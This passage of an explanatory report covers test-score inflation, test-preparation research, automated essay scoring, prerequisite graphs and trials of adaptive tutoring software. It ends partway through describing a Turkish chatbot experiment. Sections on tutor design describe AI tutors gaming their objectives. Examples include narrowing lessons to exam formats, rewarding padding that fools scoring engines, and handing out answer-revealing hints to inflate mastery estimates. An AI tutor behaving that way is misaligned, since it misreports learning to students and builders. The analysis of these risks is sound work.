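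*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is a much larger comparison, matching changes in state test scores with changes in NAEP scores for the same state, subject, grade and years between 2009 and 2024. It excludes the unusual period from 2019 to 2022 and cases where a state changed its test, which leaves 628 pairs of two-year changes. Scores rose by an average of 0.060 SD on the state tests and 0.014 SD on NAEP, a difference of about 0.05 SD every two years. From 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 SD while NAEP scores fell by 0.008 SD.

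The difference is roughly half of what earlier studies had found in smaller groups of states. It would still reach 0.25 SD over ten years if a state kept the same test and the gap persisted. Gains on state tests also poorly predicted which states had improved most. The estimates for the years since 2015 imply that a state gaining 0.10 SD more than average on its own test would have gained only about 0.02 SD more than average on NAEP. Some of that shortfall may come from errors in putting successive versions of a state test on the same scale, which would make state gains noisier without inflating them.

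### Low effort and different content

Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so their scores on an audit test such as NAEP may understate what they know. Klein and colleagues argue that this matters little for trends. If students lose 5 points through lack of effort in both 1994 and 1998, the change in scores is unaffected. The argument fails only if effort on NAEP fell over the period.

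Koretz's team checked this more directly by giving about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the district's own testing. It had the same format and difficulty but different questions, and it had no consequences either. If pupils had stopped trying, they should have done much worse on it, yet their median scores stayed within one month, or two percentile points, of their official results. Recent practice on Test B may have raised their scores enough to hide a small loss of effort. But it would have had to raise them by more than half a school year to hide a loss as large as the gap on Test C.

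Differences in what the tests cover are harder to dismiss. If a state decides to teach more statistics and tests it, students' scores will rise faster on the state test than on NAEP even if nobody coaches them. Reardon and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the 0.05 SD difference they found, and they don't claim that inflation accounts for all of it. The difference in reading might be partly because some state English tests include writing and NAEP's reading test doesn't.

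Different content is a weaker explanation in the district study. The researchers wrote another test that matched Test B and the district's curriculum in content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Because such questions may be harder for everyone, the researchers used results from two other districts to put the new test on Test B's scale. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the new test than on Test B. They had covered the content, so their scores must have depended partly on the format in which they had practised it.

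Anyone who attributes a gap between exam and audit scores to content also has to say whether the extra content on the exam matters more than what the audit test covers. In the example with 20 standards, the two tests differ in content because the exam gives four standards most of its weight. Whether the student's extra points are inflated depends on whether those four standards matter more than the others. If they don't, her exam score exaggerates what she knows, even though she answered every question honestly.

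### Richard Phelps's objections

Other critics suspect that cheating inflates scores. In the late 1980s John Cannell, a physician, reported that nearly every American state and most school districts claimed to be above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Richard Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that researchers such as Koretz blamed high stakes and teaching to the test while disregarding cheating by school staff. He calls their evidence "less than abundant" and notes that their main study did not name the district or the tests, so it is hard for others to check.

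*Teaching to the test*, an essay in Nonpartisan Education Review, reports that Cannell himself mainly blamed dishonest staff and lax security. It adds that about twenty states then had tests with serious consequences for students, but Cannell analysed only the Texas test. The journal, which Phelps founded, also published Philip Staradamskis's review of *Measuring Up*. Staradamskis writes that many of the same states gave truly high-stakes tests under tight security with no sign of score inflation. He quotes Koretz as conceding that the pressure in the 1991 district "was tame" by later standards and came mostly from publicity.

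Phelps is right that a single anonymous district is weak evidence and that cheating should be taken seriously. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own students, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in the state, so cheating may account for part of the gap there. But it doesn't explain the 1991 results well. The researchers themselves arranged a parallel form with new questions, and students did about as well on it. They should have done much worse if teachers had leaked the original questions or corrected students' answers. The research also no longer depends on that district, since Reardon and colleagues used data from across the country, although their results cannot show how much of the difference is due to cheating.

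In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps also accuses Koretz and his colleagues of wrongly claiming that there is little evidence for the benefits of testing. Ho and Polikoff's conclusion that accountability often raises achievement lends some support to this criticism.

The dispute about stakes matters less for judging an AI tutor than for school policy. A teacher may narrow her lessons only under pressure, but a tutor that maximises the score will narrow them whenever doing so adds points. Tighter security, the remedy that follows from Phelps's argument, wouldn't prevent this, because a tutor can learn what an exam repeats from published past papers.

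### What students gain from test preparation

Experiments can isolate the effect of test preparation, whereas audits of states and districts compare whole school systems, where many things change at once. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies that compared prepared students with a control group. Most concerned American college admission tests or English tests such as the TOEIC and IELTS. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

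The researchers estimate that the true effects of different programmes vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of programmes would be no better for scores than what the control group did. Longer courses were not reliably better. Nearly all the studies tested courses led by teachers, so they provide evidence about kinds of preparation but little evidence about software.

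Hao and colleagues use a framework with four explanations for why preparation raises a score. The explanations differ in whether the student has learned any of the subject.

| Reason the score rises | What has changed for the student | Whether she has learned the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | She no longer loses time or marks because the test is strange to her | No, but her score may become more accurate |
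| Test-taking skill | She guesses and eliminates options better | No |
| Subject knowledge or skills specific to the test | She can answer more of its questions | Yes, if she can also answer questions on the same material in other forms |
| General ability | She reasons or reads better in any setting | Yes |

Critics of test preparation usually undervalue familiarity with the test. A student who misreads the instructions on her first TOEIC will score below her real level of English, and an hour with a sample paper corrects that. The benefit soon runs out, so if a tutor keeps raising her score after the first few practice papers, something other than familiarity must be causing the gains.

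The row on subject knowledge covers most of what a tutor does and is also the hardest to judge. It includes both a student who now understands decimals and one who can add them only in a vertical layout. One can tell the two apart by changing the questions. If a student's gain disappears when the numbers are written side by side, what she learned was specific to the test.

The studies support the first three explanations better than the last. Programmes that taught test-taking skills raised scores by 0.35 SD, compared with 0.05 SD for those that didn't. Preparation aimed at the test's subject area raised scores by 0.33 SD, and narrow drilling by 0.32 SD. Broad teaching of general knowledge or skills had no detectable effect (−0.04 SD). Broad teaching may still be worthwhile, because the studies measured scores on the test that students had prepared for, and a broad course could teach a great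 deal that the test left out. General skills may also take longer to build than most of the courses lasted.

A few studies did check whether preparing for one test raised scores on others. One examined whether an IELTS course improved students' results on a different English placement test. Across four such studies, preparation raised scores on the other tests by only 0.06 SD (standard error 0.08), which could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with most of the gain being specific to the test, but four studies are too few to be sure. The true figure could plausibly be about 0.2 SD, which would mean that much of the learning carried over.

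Hao and colleagues were surprised to find little evidence that practice tests help. Programmes with timed practice tests raised scores by 0.19 SD and those without by about 0.3 SD, a difference that could be due to chance. The programmes also differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't directly test the effect of practice papers. An earlier review they cite found a gain of 0.42 SD when the practice test was identical to the real one and 0.23 SD when it was a different version, but students almost never practise on the exact paper they will sit. Programmes that used commercial workbooks did better than those that didn't (0.40 SD against 0.15 SD). This may be because workbooks usually explain and review the material as well as providing questions.

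A tutor that only gives students past questions and marks their answers may therefore raise scores less than its users expect. It would probably help more if it also taught the material behind each wrong answer, and those gains are more likely to carry over to a different test.

### Software that learns the exam

An experienced teacher can notice that an exam always gives the base and height of a triangle, or that it never asks for a proof. She may need several years of papers to notice such patterns, and her advice reaches only her own students. Software can search the same papers for thousands of patterns in an afternoon and use what it finds with every student the next day. Labels like the ones LearnOpt attaches to past NEET questions can help a student revise the right chapters or skip the rest.

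Fast searching also turns up false patterns. If software checks 1,000 possible patterns in a set of past exam papers and accepts any that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, it will accept about 50 that mean nothing. Practising a pattern raises the student's score, and can inflate it, only if the pattern also holds in later papers.

A tutor can end up coaching students for the exam without being programmed to. Suppose its question bank contains decimal sums in vertical and horizontal layouts, but the exam uses only the vertical one. If the software is trained on past users' results, it will stop assigning horizontal sums because practising them adds almost no points. The builder may never notice, since both kinds of question are labelled "adding decimals" and the student's time on that topic looks normal. To check, the builder can compare the formats students practise within each topic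 with those a teacher would want them to handle.

A company can test its users on a new official paper that the tutor has never seen to check that they haven't merely memorised answers, but this doesn't rule out inflation. A new paper from the same exam repeats the emphasis and formats that the tutor has learned to exploit. The parallel form in the 1991 study had the same limit, and did not reveal the gap that Test C did. To detect inflation, the company needs a test by different examiners, or at least one that covers the subject differently.

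### Practising against an automated scorer

Automated scoring has made essays and spoken answers easier for software to exploit, because a person no longer has to mark them. The TOEFL version of Santa reportedly scores users' practice answers with the scoring engines of ETS, the test's maker. If so, users can get marks close to those they can expect in the exam, within seconds and as often as they like. For a learner without a teacher, that is an advantage over a book of model answers.

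A typical scoring engine learns from essays that people have already marked. It measures features of each essay, such as its length, the number of grammatical errors and how rare its words are, and finds the combination that best predicts the human marks. Some of these features are part of good writing, but others, such as length, only tend to accompany it. Fluent writers usually write more in half an hour, so length predicts a good mark even if no examiner gives marks for it.

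This works well as long as students write naturally. Suppose that, among essays with equally few errors, human examiners tend to give half a mark more for each extra 50 words. An engine that has learned this pattern will give a student half a mark more for adding 50 words of memorised padding, although her English is no better. Similarly, an engine that counts pauses in speech may reward a student for quickly reciting a prepared answer and penalise one who stops to think of the right word.

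A student can raise her mark without knowing how the scoring engine works. She can submit an essay, change a few things, submit it again and keep whatever raised the mark. Some of her changes will correct real mistakes, and she may learn from those. Others will add long words or stock phrases that the engine happens to reward. The mark rises in both cases, so she can't use it to tell them apart. A tutor that uses the practice records of many thousands of users to choose exercises by their effect on the mark will have the same difficulty.

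If the exam relies on the same engine, padding raises the exam score too. If a human examiner also marks the essay, tricks that work only on the engine add less to the score. To check whether a student's essays have improved, a school can give a teacher some early and recent ones in random order, without dates or the engine's marks. If the engine's marks have risen by a full point and the teacher's by a fifth of a point on the same scale, most of the rise in the engine's marks comes from features that don't earn marks from the teacher.

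## Deciding when to fill gaps in earlier material

An audit test can reveal that a student has neglected part of a subject, but not why. One possible reason is that her tutor aims only at exam points. Another is that it compares topics one hour at a time, which can lead it to skip material that would also have raised her exam score.

A tutor that optimises for test scores easily overlooks gaps in foundational material. Filling one adds few exam points directly, and most of the benefit comes later, when the student learns other topics faster. The equal-returns rule leaves out this benefit because it treats topics as independent.

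### Fractions before algebra

In the earlier example, the student with 20 hours before her exam did best by skipping the six-hour fractions block. Now suppose that finishing the block triples the rate at which she learns algebra, from 0.05 to 0.15 an hour.

She should then start with fractions and spend about 10 of the remaining hours on algebra and 4 on geometry. She gains 27.2 points instead of 19.1. The fractions block now contributes about 12 points, 3 from the fractions questions and 9 from faster progress in algebra. That is 2 points an hour, equal to the highest rate for geometry. But a tutor that counts only the direct gain still values fractions at 0.5 points an hour and puts them last.

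With only 8 hours, she gains more by skipping fractions. She gains 9.2 points if she spends six hours on fractions and two on algebra, compared with 9.9 if she skips fractions. The two plans give equal gains when she has about 8.4 hours.

| Hours before the exam | Points gained if she skips fractions | Points gained if she starts with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
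| 14 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 27.2 |

If a tutor skips fractions with 20 hours to go, the student learns less and also scores lower, so the tutor isn't trading learning for points. It may be planning only an hour ahead, or it may have no record that algebra depends on fractions. Changing the target from exam points to knowledge would correct neither fault, because a tutor with the same fault would make the same bad plan if it maximised knowledge of these three topics, weighted as the exam weights them.

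It also matters what the student will do after the exam. With 8 hours left, skipping fractions gains her 0.7 points, but she will start her next course learning algebra at a third of the speed she could have reached. A tutor whose objective ends on exam day doesn't account for that slower learning. The extra points may be worth more to her than the faster learning if she will never study mathematics again, but almost certainly not if she has two more years of it.

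### Mapping which skills depend on which

To plan further ahead, a tutor needs a prerequisite graph, a map with an arrow from each skill to the skills that depend on it. Most graphs record only that one skill depends on another. To divide the student's time well, the tutor also needs an estimate of how much faster she will learn the later skill once she has the earlier one.

LearnOpt, the NEET planner, never selects a topic without its prerequisites. This rule would help the student with 20 hours, but it would send the student with 8 hours to fractions, and she would lose points. Verma (2025), in *Exam Readiness Index (ERI)*, proposes a different rule, based on a branch of mathematics called knowledge space theory. The tutor may recommend only skills that are one step beyond what the student knows, or their immediate prerequisites. A student who can find a common denominator, but can't yet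 add fractions with different denominators, would practise adding them before she met them in equations. Verma proves that recommendations chosen this way respect the order of the prerequisites, but reports no trial with students. The rule also doesn't determine which of the permitted skills the student should spend her time on.

Drawing a graph by hand, as Embibe did, is slow. Using chapter order, as LearnOpt does, is quicker but gives weak evidence that one topic requires another, because a book's chapters have to come in some order even when they are unrelated. Bose and Thomas note that software can find the concepts in a textbook with moderate accuracy, but that working out which concept requires which is much harder and usually needs human correction.

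Builders can also use students' answers to look for links between skills. *Unlocking Algebra* (2025), by the American education nonprofits TNTP and New Classrooms, used records from New Classrooms' online platform for 2,207 students in Algebra I, which Americans usually take by ninth grade. The platform covered 52 Algebra I skills and 95 from earlier grades, and students passed a skill by getting four out of five questions right. For each pair of skills, the researchers estimated how much knowing the earlier one raised a student's chance of passing the later one. They adjusted for how much the student knew at the start of the year, how many of the later skill's prerequisites the student had mastered and how often the student had already tried it. They called the prerequisites with the strongest links, up to three for each skill, "key predecessors".

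Finding an average rate of change in Algebra I, for example, has dozens of prerequisites going back to primary school. Its three key predecessors all come from eighth grade, and one is finding the slope of a line from two points.

Among students who started the year with gaps, those who knew few of a skill's prerequisites and none of the key ones passed 13% of their attempts at that skill. Those who knew at least 80% of the prerequisites, but fewer than half of the key ones, passed 31%. Those who knew nearly all the prerequisites, including every key one, passed 58%. If knowing the prerequisites caused the higher pass rates, a student can start on a new skill after filling a few well-chosen gaps, without going back over everything she missed.

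These links may not all be causal. A student who knows the three most relevant skills may have had a better teacher, or may be quicker at mathematics than her starting level suggests. Picking the three strongest links out of dozens also favours those that look strong by luck, as ranking topics by estimated return does. New Classrooms had separately ranked the prerequisites using expert opinion, and only 101 of the 151 links from the data were also near the top of that ranking. The other 50 may be real links that the experts underrated, or coincidences.

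A missing arrow in the graph often does more harm than a false one. In the 20-hour example, the student loses 8 points if the graph omits a real link between fractions and algebra. If the graph includes the link and it doesn't exist, she loses only about 1 point, because she still learns some fractions. With that much time, starting with fractions is worth it even if there is only a one-in-eight chance that the link is real. With 8 hours, a false arrow loses her more than 4 points and a true one gains her nothing. A graph full of false arrows could keep a fifteen-year-old on primary school arithmetic for months.

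A teacher can check whether a later skill depends on an earlier one for a particular student by comparing the problems she gets right and wrong. If she can solve 3*x* + 2 = 11 but not *x*/3 + 1/2 = 5/2, fractions are probably holding her back. The developer of an AI tutor with many users can check this more rigorously by teaching the earlier skill first to a random half of them and measuring whether that half then learns the later skill faster.

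### Mindspark in Delhi

Some of the best evidence on filling gaps comes from India, where many students are several years behind grade level. Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests each student and starts teaching at the level she has reached, whatever grade she is in. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) evaluated the program in Delhi using a lottery.

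Researchers recruited 619 students, nearly all in grades 6 to 9, from five public schools. A lottery gave 314 of them free places at after-school Mindspark centres, which offered 90 minutes a day, six days a week. Students spent half of that time on the software and half in groups of about 15, with an instructor who helped with homework and exam preparation. According to Mindspark's own diagnostic test, the average sixth-grader was about 2.5 grades behind in mathematics, and the average ninth-grader about 4.5.

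After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the losers, even though they attended only 58% of the sessions on average. The researchers wrote the tests and included questions from primary school level upwards. The winners made about twice as much progress in mathematics as the losers, and the weakest third of the losers made no detectable progress.

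On the school exams at the end of the year, the winners did 0.19 SD better in Hindi, but Muralidharan and colleagues found no significant gain in mathematics. Results from their own test suggest a reason. All the gains in mathematics came from questions below the students' grade level, which is what Mindspark had mostly been teaching them. In Hindi the students were less far behind, so the software had also given them a good deal of grade-level work.

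This is the reverse of score inflation, since the students knew more mathematics than before but their exam scores didn't show it. A school that judged Mindspark by its own mathematics exam would have concluded the program had achieved nothing. A tutor that maximised that score over those months would have gained little by teaching most of what the students learned.

The lottery winners also got extra hours and an adult's attention, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from teaching at the right level. Muralidharan and colleagues point to another randomised study in Delhi at about the same time. Its program offered students of similar age two hours of group tutoring a day, six days a week, for a year, but kept to the grade-level curriculum, and it had no detectable effect on their test scores in mathematics or language. The programs differed in other ways too, but the result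 suggests that extra hours do little for students who can't follow the material.

All three Mindspark centres closed soon after the trial because too few parents were willing to pay the fee of about $3 a month. Parents who judged the centres by their children's school marks in mathematics would have seen little benefit.

### Later trials in India

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested Mindspark during the school day in Rajasthan. Forty schools, with about 6,500 students, replaced between a quarter and a half of their mathematics and Hindi lessons with sessions on the software. After 18 months, their students scored 0.22 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than students in 40 comparison schools. Many schools also took time from other subjects to make up for the lost lessons, but the gains were nearly identical in classes where the total time for the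 subject hadn't changed.

The school exams again showed no significant gain, this time in either subject, and the estimates were slightly negative. The average eighth-grader was working at a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and more than 97% of the 3.7 million mathematics questions that Mindspark gave to eighth-graders in the second year were below their grade. Muralidharan and Singh find this partly encouraging, because the students had lost a large share of their grade-level lessons without doing significantly worse in the exam. They also acknowledge a trade-off between teaching students at their own level and teaching the curriculum.

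This result is discouraging for a student or school with limited time. In the worked example, the student makes up the time spent on fractions within nine hours, but in Rajasthan there was still no gain in exam scores after 18 months, because a student who is four grades behind has to learn a great deal before she can answer grade-level questions. Muralidharan and Singh left grades 9 and 10 out of the trial partly because students in those grades face high-stakes exams.

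Neither of these trials separates the choice of level from the rest of the program. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) did so in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, with 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8, also in Rajasthan, who all used Mindspark for mathematics. A random half got exercises at their own level, while the other half could open only exercises for their grade.

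After nine months, the students who worked at their own level scored 0.05 SD higher on average, which could easily be due to chance. But among those who started in the bottom quarter of their grade, the difference was 0.22 SD. Filling old gaps seems to have helped the students who were furthest behind and made little difference to the rest. The result for the bottom quarter is less certain than the average, because it is based on a few hundred students and is only weakly significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The schools also selected students by an entrance exam, so their weakest students were probably stronger than those in ordinary schools.

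Another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, uses a different adaptive program in more than 1,200 government schools. EducationWorld reports that a randomised trial of 14,000 students in 120 schools there between 2023 and 2025 found that students who used the software gained about 2.3 times as much as those who didn't. In The Week's *Inside PAL system* (2026), a student in class nine describes chapters that opened only after she had passed a test, and says the system helped her win a national scholarship awarded by examination. Exam success like hers didn't show up in Rajasthan's averages, and one winner's account is weak evidence that other students can expect it.

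### The American argument over remediation

Educators in the United States disagree about whether students who have fallen behind should go back to earlier material. Remediation means teaching the missed material first. The alternative, which its supporters call acceleration, keeps students on grade-level work and teaches earlier skills only when a lesson needs them.

New Classrooms' *The Iceberg Problem* (2019) argues that state tests discourage schools from filling old gaps. It describes a sixth-grade teacher whose pupils struggle to calculate with decimals because they never mastered decimal place value, a fifth-grade topic. Her principal sees her teaching place value and tells her to keep to the sixth-grade curriculum, because that is what the state will test. An AI tutor that counts only the points a lesson earns directly would make the same choice. Both may be wrong, because teaching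 place value could raise sixth-grade scores too if it helps pupils learn to calculate with decimals.

Joel Rose, the head of New Classrooms, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, as evidence that gaps build up, that the share of students proficient in mathematics falls between fourth and eighth grade in every state, whereas in reading it does not. In Atlanta it falls from 31% to 19%. We would expect this in a subject where each year depends on the last. But each grade has its own standard for "proficient", and the eighth-grade standard may be harder to reach. The figures also can't show that state tests are to blame. New Classrooms has an interest in the argument, since it runs a mathematics program that draws on material from several grades.

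TNTP argued the other side in *Accelerate, Don’t Remediate* (2021), written with Zearn, a nonprofit whose mathematics platform a quarter of American elementary students used. The report compared students who had started at the same level and found that those in classes that accelerated struggled less and learned more. Hawkins (2021), in *A better equation*, gives the difference as 27% more grade-level work. Zearn's later analysis, *Catching Up and Moving Forward*, covered 600,000 students and found that they completed twice as many grade-level lessons with acceleration as with remediation.

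TNTP and Zearn also found that students of colour and students from poorer families were more likely to get remediation, even when they had already succeeded at grade-level work. These students were repeating material they didn't need. A good mastery estimate should prevent this, but only if the school acts on it.

Zearn's chief executive, Shalinee Sharma, objects to how far back some software sends students. In Education Week's *Schools Bought Tech to Accelerate Learning. Is It Working?* (2023), she says a sixth-grader struggling with ratios doesn't need to go back two grades and probably just needs a few more minutes of help or a different explanation. According to the Texas Education Agency's slides *Just in Time Intervention in Math*, a long stretch of remedial lessons at the start of the year also delays everything after it and can widen the gap. In the worked example, this happens to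 the student with 8 hours, who finishes fractions with almost no time left for algebra.

The main weakness of the Zearn studies is that they count how many of this year's lessons students complete. A class that spends September on last year's material will almost inevitably complete fewer, whether or not its students are better off. Mindspark produced no gains in mathematics in Delhi on a similar measure, grade-level exam questions. Neither of Zearn's headline figures shows how students did on a test outside the platform. Teachers also chose which approach to use (Education Week, 2021), and they may have sent students back for good reasons that a comparison of starting levels misses.

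The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. "In acceleration, you do teach previous grade level content," Sharma told Education Week, but as part of the current lesson. Bailey Cato Czupryk of TNTP makes an exception for early reading, where a second-grader who sounds out words like a kindergartner needs intensive help. OSSE, the education agency in Washington, D.C., draws a similar lesson from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Its handout reports that programs to recover lost skills did poorly, and that results improved when schools retaught the prerequisites before teaching grade-level content.

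Researchers still disagree about how far back to go and for how long. A sixth-grader who lacks one fifth-grade skill can learn it in the lesson that uses it. An eighth-grader who works at a fourth-grade level lacks so many skills that teaching them this way would leave no time for the lesson itself. The American findings may therefore apply to students with a few gaps, and the Indian findings to students with hundreds.

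### The 2025 study of Algebra I

TNTP and New Classrooms had argued opposite sides of this debate before writing *Unlocking Algebra* together. Besides looking for key predecessors, they used the same records to simulate three kinds of extra support for students who started Algebra I with gaps. Each simulated student made 50 attempts at passing a skill over a school year.

| Which skills the student works on | Attempts passed | New skills gained |
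|---|---|---|
| All the skills of the earlier grade she has reached, in order | 45% | 12 |
| Algebra I skills only, in order | 28% | 14 |
| The most advanced skills whose key predecessors she knows | 50% | 25 |

The first group passed nearly as many attempts as the third, but often on skills they already had. The second group worked mostly on new material and failed most of it. TNTP and New Classrooms conclude that students learn most from the hardest work they are ready for.

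That is plausible, but the simulation's design favoured the third approach. It predicted success partly from how many key predecessors a student knew, and the third approach chose skills by the same measure. Students in the third group could also retry a skill they had failed, while those in the other two had to move on. The 14 skills in the second row are all from Algebra I, while the 25 in the third come from any grade, so a student with an Algebra I exam in May might well prefer the 14.

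According to K-12 Dive, the Gates Foundation paid for the study. The foundation's newsletter, *K12 Momentum* (2025), then reported that students who received such instruction "mastered twice as many concepts". The doubling came from the simulation, not from real students. Anyone choosing a tutor because of that figure should ask for a trial with real students.

Almost half of the students in the study's sample started Algebra I with about a third or less of the 95 earlier skills. TNTP and New Classrooms estimate that these students would need to learn about 60 more skills, or two a week for 30 weeks, on top of their normal lessons, to have a much better chance of passing the state test. If half their attempts succeeded, they would have to attempt about four skills a week. The simulation assumed one or two attempts a week, and its best approach yielded only 25 skills in a year.

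Most of the key predecessor skills for Algebra I (84%) come from seventh grade or later, which suggests that a tutor usually does not need to go back very far. But seventh-grade skills have their own prerequisites. Jon Star, who studies mathematics learning at Harvard, told Education Week that the study's level of detail was useful, but that it included too little about which skills from grades 5 to 7 best predict success in algebra.

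States have begun to write gap-filling into law and policy. TNTP and New Classrooms' *Unlocking Algebra Action Guide* (2026) describes an Indiana law that requires schools to screen all students in mathematics and give extra help to those who are behind, which can include material from earlier grades. North Dakota is piloting software that diagnoses gaps and draws up a learning plan for each student, and Texas has published criteria for supplementary materials, which encourage tools that span several grades. These measures make it easier for schools to buy a tutor that fills gaps, but the state test at the end of the year still covers a single grade.

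### Content first, then practice papers

People who prepare students for exams often see less conflict between learning and scores. Justin Skycak used to tutor students for the SAT and for AP Calculus, an American exam for university credit. His *How to Crush a Standardized Math Test* gives knowing the content thoroughly as the first rule of test preparation. Skycak was shocked by how many students and parents hoped that a few tricks could make up for missing foundations. On this view, even an unusual exam question draws on standard skills, so a student who has all of those skills has less left to work out.

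Skycak's second rule is that knowing the content is not enough. Students who eventually scored 5, the top mark, in AP Calculus typically got only 2 or 3 on their first practice exam, although they knew the material. They usually reached a solid 5 by the fourth. Skycak has students rework each question they missed until they can solve it without help, then try it again after a delay, so the gains probably come partly from learning mathematics and partly from getting used to the exam. This evidence is a tutor's experience rather than an experiment, and AP Calculus students have fewer gaps in earlier material than most students. But it fits the worked example, in which the student with 20 hours gained most by starting with the basics.

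Skycak advises students to finish learning the content at least six weeks before the exam, then split each day between practice papers and review. A planning tutor can produce a similar order if it has the exam date and a sound prerequisite graph. Early on, it will assign work on the gaps that, once filled, speed up the most later learning. As the exam approaches, there is less time to benefit from faster learning, so the tutor will switch to the topics that add points directly. If a student first opens the app a week before the exam, the tutor may have to leave her gaps unfilled, but it should tell her what they are so she can fill them afterwards.

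## Telling success in practice from lasting learning

Studying fractions before an algebra exam helps a student only if she can still add them without hints when she reaches the algebra. A tutor's records are a poor guide to whether she can, because they contain her answers during practice, often minutes after an explanation and sometimes with help. Those answers can improve a great deal while she learns little that lasts.

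### Performance and learning

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review several decades of experiments on the difference between performance and learning. They define performance as what people can do during practice or straight after it, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Some ways of practising improve one but worsen the other.

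In one experiment, students learned to calculate the volumes of four shapes. One group did four problems on the first shape, then four on the next, and so on, while another group did the problems in mixed order. The group that practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. This is probably because a student who does four similar problems in a row knows, after the first, which formula to use. In a mixed set she has to work out which formula applies, as she will in an exam.

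Spreading practice over several days, known as spacing, has a similar effect. High school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. Both groups did equally well on a test right after their last session, but a week later the students who had spaced their study remembered more words. Spacing can also slow early progress. When British postal workers learned to type postcodes, those who practised for several hours a day reached a given standard in fewer days, but those who practised less each day retained the skill better.

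Varied practice can prepare students for a test better than practising exactly what the test will ask. Children who practised throwing beanbags at a target from 2 and 4 feet were later more accurate from 3 feet than children who had practised only from 3 feet. This is weak evidence about subjects like algebra, but it is a reason for a tutor to vary its questions.

Recalling a method from memory is harder than rereading it, and a student who tries will make more mistakes at first. Yet learning often improves when students retrieve information and work through their errors instead of looking at solutions, as Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) note in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Bjork (1999) warns that rapid improvement in training can lead learners to overestimate how much they will retain.

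### Rewarding a tutor for right answers

Suppose a student would answer 95% of questions on an old topic correctly and 50% on a new one. A tutor rewarded for the share of correct answers will assign the old topic, where she has less to learn. If a detailed hint raises her score on the new topic from 50% to 90%, the tutor will give the hint every time, even when she could have managed without it. It will also group similar questions right after an explanation, because students answer best then.

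Chatbots give a lot of help even without such a reward. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 of a chatbot's replies to students on a university AI course. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55% of replies, explained an approach in 40% and gave a hint in 0.3%. Knowing how much help students received did little to improve predictions of their exam scores, but nearly all the students received a lot, so the data can't show how they would have done with less.

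A builder might instead reward the tutor for raising its own estimate of the student's mastery. This works if the model behind the estimate is accurate. In Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the rises after right answers and the falls after wrong ones then cancel out on average, so the estimate grows only by the learning the model predicts from each question. But if the model is wrong about some questions, the tutor can raise its estimate fastest by choosing those questions.

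The earlier BKT example shows how much there is to gain. As before, the student starts at 0.40, the learning rate is 0.10 and the tutor assumes a guess rate of 0.25.

| Question | Her chance of a right answer | Tutor's average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question with four options | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Two of the four options are easy to rule out | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| A hint gives away the answer | 1.00 | 0.74 |

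The student's real chance of knowing the skill afterwards is at most 0.46 in every row. But the question with the hint raises the estimate more than five times as much as the ordinary question does, so the tutor will favour the question with the hint.

Oreopoulos and colleagues' experiment shows that a platform's own measure of mastery can rise without lasting learning. More than 6,000 American middle-school students used NUMI, a mathematics platform, for one class period in March 2026. A randomly chosen half had to get three answers right in a row before moving on from an exercise. Among students without an AI tutor, this rule raised the share who got three in a row in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Students under the rule also attempted 4.6 more questions and spent nearly 7 more minutes on that exercise. On a test about a week later, they did no better than students without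 the rule, though the test had only four questions and could have missed a small benefit. A tutor rewarded for runs of right answers would still have been credited with a large success.

### When cramming is rational

Cramming is massed practice just before a test. Soderstrom and Bjork find that massed practice is often better than spaced practice in the short term. A student whose exam is tomorrow may therefore be right to cram, and she has no time to space her study anyway.

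With more time, the choice depends on what she will need later. Suppose an hour of study the night before the exam adds 6 points to her score but leaves only 1 point's worth of knowledge by next term. The same hour spread over three weeks adds 5 points and leaves 4. Cramming gains her 1 exam point but loses 3 points of later knowledge, so it is better only if an exam point is worth more than three times as much to her as a point of later knowledge. That is plausible for someone a point short of a pass in a subject she will never use again, but not for a student nurse learning to calculate doses.

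Most of the hours in a two-month study plan fall weeks before the exam, and what a student learns in them earns points only if she remembers it. A tutor that maximises the exam score over those two months therefore benefits from spacing practice, provided it models forgetting. Standard BKT doesn't, so a tutor that relies on it calculates no benefit from returning to a skill after a week. Rewarding the tutor for the student's performance at the end of each session is worse still, because it favours whatever she has just practised. A better plan spaces most of the work and leaves the last evening for a quick review.

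### The experiment in Turkey

Help from a chatbot can widen the gap between success in practice and learning even more than a poor schedule does. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbot help with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025). About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

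The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice:

- The control group had the textbook and their notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-4.
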